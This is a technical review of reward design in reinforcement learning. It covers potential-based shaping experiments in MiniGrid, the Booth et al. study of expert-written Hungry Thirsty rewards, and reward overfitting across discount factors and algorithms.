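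The difference between the two potentials makes sense given how unguided agents fail. By the end of training, they rarely die in the lava but run out of time, usually without crossing the barrier, because they have not found the opening. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line often leads into the barrier. On the wall task, unguided agents already succeeded nearly every time, so guidance could not improve their results much.

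The agents learned neither task in any of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus. They had found a positive reward cycle, in which they stepped back and forth between two neighbouring squares. Each cycle takes six actions, including the turns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that repeating it forever has a discounted value of about 2, roughly what an agent gets for reaching the goal.

### Why stepping into lava pays

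Shaping made the agents die more often early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of unguided runs ended in lava, compared with 28.9% of runs with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the 5 × 5 view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

This can happen because a final state must have a potential of zero. Lava ends the run, so its potential is zero, while every other square short of the goal has a negative potential. Stepping into lava from a square with a potential of −0.5 therefore earns a shaping reward of 0.5, but the best step towards the goal from the same square earns only about 0.12.

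Even so, dying is never the best policy. From that square, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.5 on any path to a final state. An agent that steps into lava gets all 0.5 at once, while one that walks to the goal gets it gradually and then earns the task reward as well. An agent that has rarely reached the goal has little evidence of the task reward, and its critic has not yet learned the value of the shaping rewards still to come, so the immediate 0.5 looks attractive. The straight-line potential probably did more damage because it also drew agents towards the lava.

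Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep the agents out of the lava by lowering the potential of the squares next to it by a further 0.118. This did not help, and 56.3% of early runs ended in lava. In hindsight, the change was likely to backfire because the lava itself still had a potential of zero, so lowering the potential beside it raised the reward for stepping in by 0.118. The change also lowered the potential of the opening, which is in the same row as the lava. Positive potentials would turn the reward for entering the lava into a penalty, but they would impose a similar penalty on the last step into the goal.

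Early deaths in a simulation only waste time, but on a physical robot they could mean broken parts. Policy invariance doesn't prevent them, because it doesn't constrain what the agent does while it learns. Shaping can also make an agent too cautious. In a grid-world experiment on safe learning, *RECREG* (2026) reports that an automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. Another shaping method improved both safety and performance with the same algorithm.

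### Three failures without an explanation

On the wall task with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while the other seven succeeded in at least 94% of runs. The three circled until time ran out. The per-step term was an obvious possible cause. With negative potentials, it gives the agent a small reward on every step, even for turning on the spot, and those rewards can add up to more than 3 over 324 steps. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, about 2.5 to 2.8 compared with 2.1.

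Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to every non-final potential, which turned the per-step bonus into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, and the rest looped about as often as before, so the per-step term cannot be the whole cause. The researchers suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The critic may have struggled because the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, while the critic's input covers only a small patch of it. Their software also rescaled rewards during training, which may have distorted the shaping.

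The study covers two small tasks and uses one set of PPO settings, without tuning the settings for each kind of guidance. The experimenters chose the test with the added constant after seeing the failures, so it is exploratory. The shortest-path potential also carries information that the agent cannot see, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of supplying it through the reward. Computing shortest paths requires a map, and a designer who had one could solve these mazes without training an agent.

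### Evidence that shaping speeds up learning

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that guiding an agent with an estimate of the optimal values can reduce the number of states it has to explore. Their agent receives an estimate Ṽ(s) and a factor β such that the optimal value of a state s never exceeds βṼ(s). It scales its exploration bonuses by the estimate and caps its own value for each state at βṼ(s).

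Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at the right end. Without guidance, it has to explore both halves. But if the cap shows that the first square on the left is worth less than the starting square, the agent stops going left after a limited number of visits and never explores the rest of that half. Gupta and colleagues bound the total reward the agent loses while learning, and the bound's main term depends on the number of states the agent cannot use the estimate to rule out in this way, rather than the total number of states.

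Their simulations in small mazes were consistent with this. Guidance helped most in a corridor with a useless half, and much less in one where all exploration led the same way. However, the agent did not receive γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward, so the result shows that knowing roughly what states are worth can reduce the exploration needed, but not that a potential-based reward will do the same.

Grześ shows that shaping may fail to guide exploration in the R-max algorithm. R-max learns a model of its environment and explores by assuming that any state it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible return. When it plans, its simulated paths stop at these unknown states. If the unknown states have potentials of zero, the shaping cancels out of every plan, and the agent explores exactly as it would without shaping, however informative the other potentials are. To guide R-max, the designer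 has to give the unknown states potentials of zero or more, with higher values for more promising states.

Even the ideal potential can fail to help. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO agents to act as a broker in a simulated market where the best action in every state was already known mathematically. Using the exact optimal value function as the potential brought no reliable improvement across five training runs per setting. Training the networks directly on the best actions showed that they could represent those actions, but the critics could not reliably rank two similar actions. Shaping may not have helped with this because it does not change the small differences in value between actions in the same state.

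Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, had more success with a potential that needs no knowledge of the task. They set Φ to the agent's current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a scale η, so the potential changes as the agent learns. They trained agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs for each of six values of η and five runs without shaping. With the best η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6.

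Those figures probably overstate the gain, because choosing the best of six settings after the fact favours lucky runs. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that their method converges if η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the discount factor they used, but the smallest η they tried on Atari was 0.5, so the proof doesn't cover those results. They also show that, for one simple learning rule, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Their Atari agents used a more complicated rule, but some of the gain may still have come from faster updates rather than better guidance.

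Evidence from robotics points to a different benefit, more consistent results. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. Ten agents received hints favouring an upright posture, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned joints as ordinary rewards, ten received the same hints as potentials, and ten received no hints. The agents given potentials learned only marginally faster, but their results varied much less from run to run, with a variance of 0.95 against 1.91 for ordinary rewards and 2.03 for no hints.

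The potentials were also easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the agents with potentials performed consistently, while those with ordinary rewards increasingly followed the hint at the expense of the task. Rewarding an upright posture was especially harmful because a running body sways and leans.

The agents without hints learned to run with their legs turned inwards, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The potentials are not supposed to change which gait is best, so policy invariance alone gives no reason to expect this correction from them. But the agents may not have found the best gait, and the potentials seem to have led them to a better one than they would have reached otherwise.

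Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping term because including it had made learning erratic, although this gave up strict invariance. With γ = 0.99, this amounts to keeping the hint as an ordinary reward at a hundredth of its weight, which may be why the omission did no visible harm.

### What the guarantee is worth in a limited run

The MiniGrid experiments allow a fairly direct estimate of what the potential-based form contributes, because the one-sided bonus and the straight-line potential used the same distances. With the 7 × 7 view, 17 of 20 agents with the potential learned their task at least partly, compared with none of the 20 with the bonus. But 19 of 20 agents with no guidance learned too, so the potential-based form removed most of the harm from the distance hint without making it useful.

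A poorly chosen potential can use up a fixed training budget before the agent learns to reach the goal. But the reward still favours reaching it, so the agent may still learn to do so with more steps or better exploration. If a bonus rewards circling, further training tends to reinforce the circling.

The guarantee also makes the shaped return a fair measure of progress, if the designer discounts it and handles the ends of episodes correctly. Training software commonly plots undiscounted totals, which can mislead. In the three failed runs on the wall task, these totals made looping until time ran out look better than reaching the goal.

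A designer who measures performance on the task itself may reasonably give up some of this protection for faster or steadier learning, as Jeon and colleagues did. The designer should also measure agents trained on the task reward alone. On the wall task with the 5 × 5 view, those agents did better than any of the shaped ones. Without that comparison, seven successes out of ten with the shortest-path potential could have looked like evidence that the guidance worked.

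## Rewards that specify the wrong task: the expert study of Booth et al.

Potential-based shaping protects a task reward that someone has already written correctly. Booth and colleagues studied what happens when people write the whole reward themselves by the usual trial and error, changing it if the agent performs poorly. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a small task. Sixteen submitted an *invalid task specification*, a reward function whose optimal policy does worse on the task metric than the best available policy.

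### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues adapted the task slightly from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). An agent lives on a small grid for 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between squares. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step.

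The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and go back for more water.

A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The list [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the metric exactly, and Booth and colleagues call it the sparse reward. The agent's position has no effect on the reward, so a designer cannot reward the agent for approaching the food. The designer can guide the agent only by rewarding or penalising thirst, or by varying the penalty for hunger.

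Some guidance of this kind does help. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps, and those that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly. The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a hungry agent only 0.04 less if it is also thirsty. Every reward that did better than the best one ignoring thirst included some penalty for thirst, but the benefit was limited to a narrow range around 0.04. Some rewards favoured avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent ate too little.

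### One hour to train an agent

The participants, from four US research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth.

Each participant worked in a programming notebook, choosing a reward function, one of three learning algorithms and the algorithm's settings, including the discount factor. They had to train at least three agents, could train more if time allowed, and talked through their reasoning as they worked. Five minutes before the end, they submitted the best configuration they had tried. Each participant was paid $40 for the session and would earn another $10 if their configuration finished in the top ten when the researchers trained it again.

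During training, the notebook plotted the task metric, the return on the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could therefore make the comparison that Knox recommends for catching a bad shaping term. But each plot covered only one placement of the food and water, because the notebook chose new corners at random for each agent and kept them fixed for that agent's lifetime. Four of the 12 possible placements put the food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing that arrangement.

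The first 12 participants used a 6 × 6 grid. Many of them struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

### Testing the reward without the learner

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to judge the reward separately from the learner. Value iteration needs a model of the environment but no training. They computed an approximately optimal policy for the sparse reward with γ = 0.99, and another for the participant's reward with the participant's own choice of γ. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes with the same random seed. If the two policies kept the agent fed for the same number of steps on average, the reward was valid for that placement. A reward that was valid for every placement *encoded the task*.

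| Grid | Participants | Valid with adjacent corners | Valid with opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Eleven participants thus seem to have submitted a reward that worked when the food was close to the water and failed when it was far away. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

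The paper's claim that a majority of experts failed to encode the task depends on combining the two grids. On the 4 × 4 grid, 8 of 18 failed, which is fewer than half. The overall failure rate was 53%, but with 30 participants its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 70%. It is safer to conclude that failure was common than that most experts fail.

Nearly all the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although any of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward. Booth and colleagues find this striking, but the participants had reasons to shape. As the paper notes, guidance about hunger or thirst lets many algorithms solve the task faster. The bonus depended on performance added up over all of training, which favoured fast learners, and with only an hour, participants had little time to wait for a slow one. They seem to have lacked a way to tell how much guidance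 was too much.

### Why P23's agent stays at the water

Participant P23 submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives the agent the most when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, half as much when it is only one of these, and a small penalty when it is both. P23 worked on the 4 × 4 grid, where, according to the paper, the food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest placement and 9 in the hardest. The reward is valid when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the optimal policy under this reward keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty, which the agent can achieve by standing at the water and drinking.

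A rough estimate, made for this report, not taken from the study, shows how the distance changes the best policy. Suppose the agent either stays at the water permanently or makes repeated trips to the food. On each trip, it drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back. If it becomes thirsty on the way out, it turns back immediately.

The chance of reaching food D moves away before thirst returns is 0.9ᴰ, or 73% for 3 moves and 39% for 9. An agent that gets there eats ten times on average. The average trip, including abandoned ones and counting the drink, lasts 21 − 10 × 0.9ᴰ steps, which is 13.7 for the nearer food and 17.1 for the farther food. The table shows how the agent divides its time and the resulting average reward per step.

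| Behaviour | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | P23's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water | 9% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Fetches food 3 moves away | 22% | 25% | 5% | 48% | 0.62 |
| Fetches food 9 moves away | 39% | 38% | 2% | 20% | 0.39 |

Fetching food earns more reward than staying at the water only when the food is within about seven moves. At nine moves, the agent spends so much of its time walking while thirsty that staying earns more. Yet fetching food scores higher on the task metric at any distance. Even at nine moves, it would keep the agent fed for about 45 of its 200 steps, compared with none if the agent stayed at the water.

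The estimate ignores discounting, exploration and the end of the run. It also assumes that drinking again does not delay the return of thirst. If it does, staying at the water earns 0.50 per step, and the comparison has the same result at both distances. The figure of 9 steps is a little odd, since every route between opposite corners of a 4 × 4 grid takes an even number of moves. At 8 or 10 moves, fetching earns 0.41 or 0.36, so the agent would still stay at the water.

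### Scoring states when the agent adds up rewards

To find out how the participants arrived at their rewards, Booth and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in interviews and similar material. They wrote 990 short summaries, one for each statement in the session transcripts, then grouped the summaries into 212 narrow themes and the narrow themes into 10 broad ones.

The most telling pattern was what Booth et al. call weighing state goodness. In their comments, 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and then gave each a number to match. P25, for example, reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to avoid thirst than hunger. P25 therefore chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], whose optimal policy is to drink indefinitely. Given the time shares in the table, P25's agent would average 0.18 per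 step if it stayed at the water and −0.08 if it fetched food 9 moves away.

A learning algorithm instead adds up the rewards over a run, so a state's effect on the return depends on how long the agent can stay there as well as on the state's reward. P25 gave the best state more than three times the reward of being hungry but not thirsty. But the agent can collect the smaller reward on nearly every step by staying at the water, while a trip to distant food puts it in the best state only a fifth of the time.

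The order of the scores therefore does not determine what the agent should do. Suppose P23 had kept the same order but lowered the two middle numbers, giving [−0.05, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0]. Fetching food 9 moves away would average 0.26 per step and staying at the water would average 0.18, so the agent would make the trip. A designer who only ranks the states has no reason to choose one list over the other.

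Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One of them, P23, warned during the session against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". The reward P23 submitted has this fault.

P23's explanation was also not quite right, because the agent's behaviour depends on the differences between the four numbers, not their signs. Every run lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.5 from each number lowers every policy's total by the same amount. The resulting reward, [−0.55, 0, 0, 0.5], no longer gives the agent a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet the agent still does best by staying at the water. Under P23's reward, a hungry agent gains 0.55 per step by getting rid of thirst, while an agent that isn't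 thirsty gains only 0.5 by getting rid of hunger. In the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, the corresponding figures are 0.04 and 0.51.

Booth and colleagues conclude that the rewards were invalid mainly because participants neglected accumulation. P23's and P25's cases fit that explanation well, but the evidence that it was the main cause is less direct. The paper doesn't report how many of the 25 participants who ranked states submitted valid rewards. At least nine must have, since only 16 rewards failed in total. Ranking states is evidently a risky way to choose reward values, but it doesn't always produce an invalid reward.

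The notebook may also have encouraged the habit of considering states one at a time, because the experts had to enter one number per state. Another possible cause is the word "reward" itself. Knox, a co-author of the study, asks in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* whether the word is harming reward design. In everyday use, a reward is a response to something good. Someone asked for a "cost per step" might think more readily about the total.

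### Good values in the wrong place

The participants' rewards can be read more charitably as estimates of value. P25 correctly judged that a hungry agent is better off without thirst, because such an agent can eat as soon as it reaches the food. But this judgement concerns the agent's prospects, which a value function measures. P25 entered it as a reward, so the agent was rewarded again on every step for having good prospects, whether or not it acted on them.

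Such a judgement belongs in a potential. P25 could have used the sparse reward and added the same four numbers as potentials. Ignoring discounting, a hungry agent would then gain 1.3 when it quenched its thirst and lose 1.3 when it became thirsty again. Standing at the water would bring no lasting gain, and fetching food would remain the best policy at any distance.

Participants could not use potential-based shaping in the study, because the notebook let them assign a reward only to the current combination of hunger and thirst, not to a change from one combination to another. The results therefore don't show whether experts would use it, or use it well, if they could.

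### The same habit in non-experts

Booth and colleagues connect their finding with earlier work on training agents through live human feedback. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people to teach a simulated robot to reach a goal on a grid of 30 squares. The trainers watched the robot move and pressed one key for approval, worth 1, or another for disapproval, worth −1. The robot learned to predict how its trainer would reward each action in each square, and planned its actions to maximise the predicted rewards.

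Trainers tended to give more approval than disapproval, and 86.6% of them created positive reward cycles (Knox and Stone call these "positive circuits"). As on the four-state chain, a higher discount factor γ made looping more attractive than finishing. Performance was best when γ was low and fell sharply as γ approached 1. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action that the trainer would approve of most, so it treats the feedback much as the trainer meant it.

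Both groups apparently made the same mistake of using reward to grade the present moment, but it caused different problems. Knox and Stone's trainers were too generous in a task that ended at the goal. When Knox and Stone changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and the rewards continued, performance was generally high at every discount factor they tried below 1. Hungry Thirsty has no goal state that ends the run, so generosity alone does no harm there.

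Making the agent short-sighted would not fix the experts' rewards either. A trainer who approves of each correct step shows the agent which way to go from every square, but the four reward values in Hungry Thirsty don't indicate a direction. An agent with γ = 0 would therefore have no reason to head for food several moves away.

### How far the results extend

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one, very small domain. In some respects that makes the result more worrying, because real tasks offer more ways to go wrong. The reward in the study had only four numbers, the rules fitted on a page, and a correct answer was available in the task description. On the other hand, a designer working on a real task usually has more than an hour, can consult colleagues, and may notice a failure that the participants had no chance to see.

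Two later studies give some idea of how well the result generalises, although each had only 11 participants. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards, taken from Booth and colleagues' data or rescaled from them. When practitioners saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. These pairs were probably harder than average, because the researchers had chosen rewards that ranked states short-sightedly or differed in scale, but choosing between two rewards was also easier than writing one from scratch.

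Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. All their participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They adjusted the weights on eight reward features to match an expert's preferences between video clips, without training agents along the way. The five who worked without a summary score of that match changed their weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, those figures imply that roughly one reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did.

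This suggests that the difficulty is not limited to Hungry Thirsty or to students. The Lunar Lander result is weaker evidence about the cause, because Muslimani and colleagues measured trained agents and did not compute optimal policies. An agent can fail to land because the reward is hard to learn from or because the reward's optimal policy is wrong.

Booth and colleagues' test of validity is precise but strict. It requires the same score as the optimal policy for the sparse reward, so a reward that makes the agent miss an occasional meal fails just as P23's does. The researchers do not report how much worse the invalid rewards were, although they say the resulting policies were often unrecognisable as what the expert intended.

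The test result also depends on the participant's discount factor. The milder version of P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0], favours fetching distant food at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.8, the same estimate gives a discounted return of about 0.89 for fetching and 0.91 for staying at the water, so the same reward would fail. A participant could therefore have made a valid reward invalid just by lowering γ to make learning easier. Such a failure is a real error, since the agent maximises the discounted return, but it comes from the reward function and the discount factor together.

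An invalid reward does not always produce a bad agent, either. As on the four-state chain, a learner that explores little may not find the wrong behaviour that maximises the reward, so a participant could see good scores on the task metric and submit an invalid reward.

The study could measure all this only because the task metric was known and correct. Even an established benchmark can have a poor task metric. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated humanoid scored well on the standard walking reward by hopping backwards.

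### Bad guidance or bad reward design?

As evidence about shaping, the study is fairly direct. The sparse reward was a valid statement of the task, and the participants could have entered it in a few seconds. The invalid rewards were therefore the result of departing from it. P23's departure becomes clear if one subtracts the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] from the submitted one, which leaves the shaping term

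F = [−0.05, 0.5, −0.5, 0]

This term gives the agent 0.5 for every step on which it is hungry but not thirsty, and the reward stops as soon as it eats. A designer who saw F written out separately would be more likely to notice the problem than one who saw only the sum.

But the participants did not necessarily see themselves as adding guidance to a task reward. Many seem to have started with the four states and asked how good each one was. These participants went wrong before any decision to shape, by treating the reward as a set of grades. Someone who thinks of rewards this way could also misstate a task for which no correct reward was available to begin with.

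Some evidence suggests that practitioners also work like this outside the laboratory. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, and let them choose more than one answer. Fifteen said they had written the first version using intuition and considering how the agent would learn, while ten said they had specified a performance objective. Seven said they had seen their agent exploit a loophole in the reward.

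Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice. This should help with the first kind of error, because the guidance can then be inspected. It might not help with the second, because a designer who grades states could do so in both functions. The study did not test the recommendation, since each participant filled in only one reward function.

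## Rewards that work only with the algorithm they were tuned on

A reward can specify a task correctly and still produce a poor agent, because the result also depends on the algorithm that learns from it. Most designers test the reward and algorithm together. Knox describes the usual process as a loop in which designers write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train an agent and, if it behaves badly, change the reward and train again. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners (92%) had refined their most recent reward by trial and error. Knox reports that trial and error was also used for all eight self-driving papers whose authors explained how they had designed their rewards.

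Only two of the 24 practitioners had judged a reward by scoring example runs, which requires no training, while 18 had watched what the agent did after training. When the agent stopped improving too early, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. Changing the reward can make up for a weakness in the algorithm, and a designer who has tried only one algorithm may not realise that this is why the change helped.

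### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues define a *learning context* as an algorithm, its settings, and an environment without its reward function. Let M(τ) be the task metric's score for a run τ, D the whole range of contexts in which someone might use the reward, and D₁ the contexts in which the designer tuned it. A reward r₁ is *overfit* to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

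E[M(τ) | r₁, D₁] > E[M(τ) | r₂, D₁]

E[M(τ) | r₁, D] < E[M(τ) | r₂, D]

Agents trained on r₁ do better on the task than agents trained on r₂ in the contexts used for tuning, but worse on average across all contexts.

Booth and colleagues adapted this from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. A model overfits when it performs better than another model on the examples it was trained on but worse on new ones. Here the reward function corresponds to the model, the tuning contexts to the training examples, and the remaining contexts to the new examples.

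The comparison is imperfect because designers do not draw contexts at random. As Booth and colleagues point out, someone who has just tried a reward with one algorithm will probably adjust that algorithm's settings before trying another, so ten rounds of tuning may involve only one algorithm. Whether a reward counts as overfit also depends on the choice of D. A reward that is overfit when D covers every algorithm in use may be good for a designer who will only ever use one.

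### Changing the discount factor and the learning rate

To test how much context matters, Booth and colleagues returned to Hungry Thirsty, where a reward function is a list of four numbers, written [hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]. They let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions.

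They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward in each context, varying either the discount factor γ or the learning rate α. An agent's score was the total number of steps on which it was fed during 2,000 training runs of 200 steps each, so both fast learning and good final behaviour raised the score. They then retrained agents 1,000 times on some of the rewards with the most striking results. The table gives the midpoints of the intervals they report for four of these rewards, with α = 0.05. Each interval extends about 7,600 either side of its midpoint.

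| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 12,600 | 94,300 | not reported |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,100 | 81,600 | 9,900 |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 60,100 | not reported | 98,700 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 107,300 | 100,700 |

The first two rewards fit the definition of overfitting. The first scores higher at γ = 0.8, but averaged over γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, it scores about 53,000 and the second about 90,000. A designer who tuned only at γ = 0.8 would have picked the reward with the lower average.

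The first reward probably fails at γ = 0.99 because it makes learning slow. An agent that stays hungry forever has a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −5 at γ = 0.8. Q-values that start near zero are therefore far too high at γ = 0.99, and the agent keeps exploring until they fall. On a 6 × 6 grid, 400,000 updates spread evenly over the Q table would move the values about a fifth of the way to −100, but nearly all the way to −5.

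The second reward fails at γ = 0.5 for a different reason. It gives a hungry agent 0.05 less per step when the agent is not thirsty, and at this discount factor food six moves away is worth only 1/64 of its full value. The agent's best policy is therefore never to drink, which means it can hardly ever eat. This is an invalid task specification, and better learning would not fix it. Because γ is both part of the task and a setting of the algorithm, the experiments that vary γ mix the two faults.

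The fourth reward did well at all three discount factors. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step, so it ranks policies exactly as the metric does. Booth and colleagues ran 18 follow-up tests of whether the best reward for one context beat the leading rewards from another, and 16 confirmed that it did. In the other two, the fourth reward did at least as well as the rewards that had come first at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 in the initial round of ten trials. It was less robust to the learning rate. At α = 0.25 its score fell to about 53,800, while the best reward there scored 76,700.

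### Comparing whole rankings

Striking cases do not show how common the problem is. For that, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by score in each context and compared the rankings using *Kendall's rank correlation*, τ. The calculation takes every pair of rewards and checks whether the two contexts put them in the same order. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

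Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If three rewards rank A, B, C in one context and B, A, C in another, two pairs keep their order and one swaps, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

They also compared Q-learning with DDQN, which replaces the Q table with neural networks, and with PPO and A2C, which both train a policy alongside a critic. Neural networks take longer to train, so this comparison covered only 107 rewards. Participants in the expert study wrote all of them, and each was valid at least when the food and water were in adjacent corners.

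| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
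| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Which of two rewards works better with DDQN is therefore almost no guide to which works better with A2C. Reward rankings are most alike for PPO and A2C, the two algorithms with the most similar design, but even these don't match closely.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. Each score averages only ten trials, and chance differences between trials pull τ towards zero. Even two rankings from the same context would not match perfectly, so their correlation would be a fairer standard than 1. With 107 rewards, τ is also uncertain by roughly ±0.13.

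The most extreme result shows how noisy the scores are. Over 5,000 training runs, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 fed steps per run, but 107 with A2C, or one fed step in every 47 runs. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, the interval was 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. (A true score cannot be negative, but the method used to calculate the interval can produce negative values.) The midpoints are about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by almost half. A smaller gap was to be expected, since they had picked this reward because its original gap was unusually large. The intervals still do not overlap, so the difference is well supported.

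For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], which suggests that the experts' guidance didn't help either algorithm.

### How often the experts overfit

In the expert study, participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average before submitting one. Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on all of these rewards, with fixed settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with at least one algorithm, any rejected reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 (equivalent to four more fed steps per run). Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier placements, 15 (68%) had overfit.

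Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1] multiplied by 100. Its proportions are similar to those of the rejected reward, so the low score may be mostly due to the size of the numbers. Multiplying a reward by 100 does not change the optimal policy, but it makes a neural network's errors 100 times larger, and settings that suit small errors may then work poorly. Another participant, P25, said during the session, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important".

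The 68% figure comes from a lenient test. Participants counted as overfitting if their submitted reward did worse than a rejected one with at least one of three algorithms, and each additional rejected reward made a gap by chance more likely. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so it never checked the first half of the definition, that the submitted reward did better where the participant had tuned it. Some participants may have chosen a poor reward without overfitting. Under a stricter test, which averaged each reward's score over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit.

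### Valid but overfit, invalid but successful

An overfit reward can still have the right optimal policy. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which did well at γ = 0.8 and badly at γ = 0.99, is higher only when the agent is fed and not thirsty. The agent is still not thirsty after nine in ten meals, so the expected reward rises in proportion to the number of meals and ranks policies in the same order as the task metric. Checking the optimal policy would therefore not reveal the overfitting.

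Two valid rewards can lead to different results just because they differ in scale. The reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is the task metric multiplied by 10.5, minus a constant. Agents trained on it scored about 300,000 with Q-learning but 60,000 with A2C, even though the unscaled metric was the best reward for A2C.

Conversely, a reward with the wrong optimum can suit a limited learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that searches three corridors for worms. Whenever the bird eats a worm, a new one appears in a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only from the same square, and it cannot remember where it has looked, so it cannot plan a proper search. The table shows how many worms different agents ate per 10,000 steps.

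| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for worms and for varying its actions | 745 |
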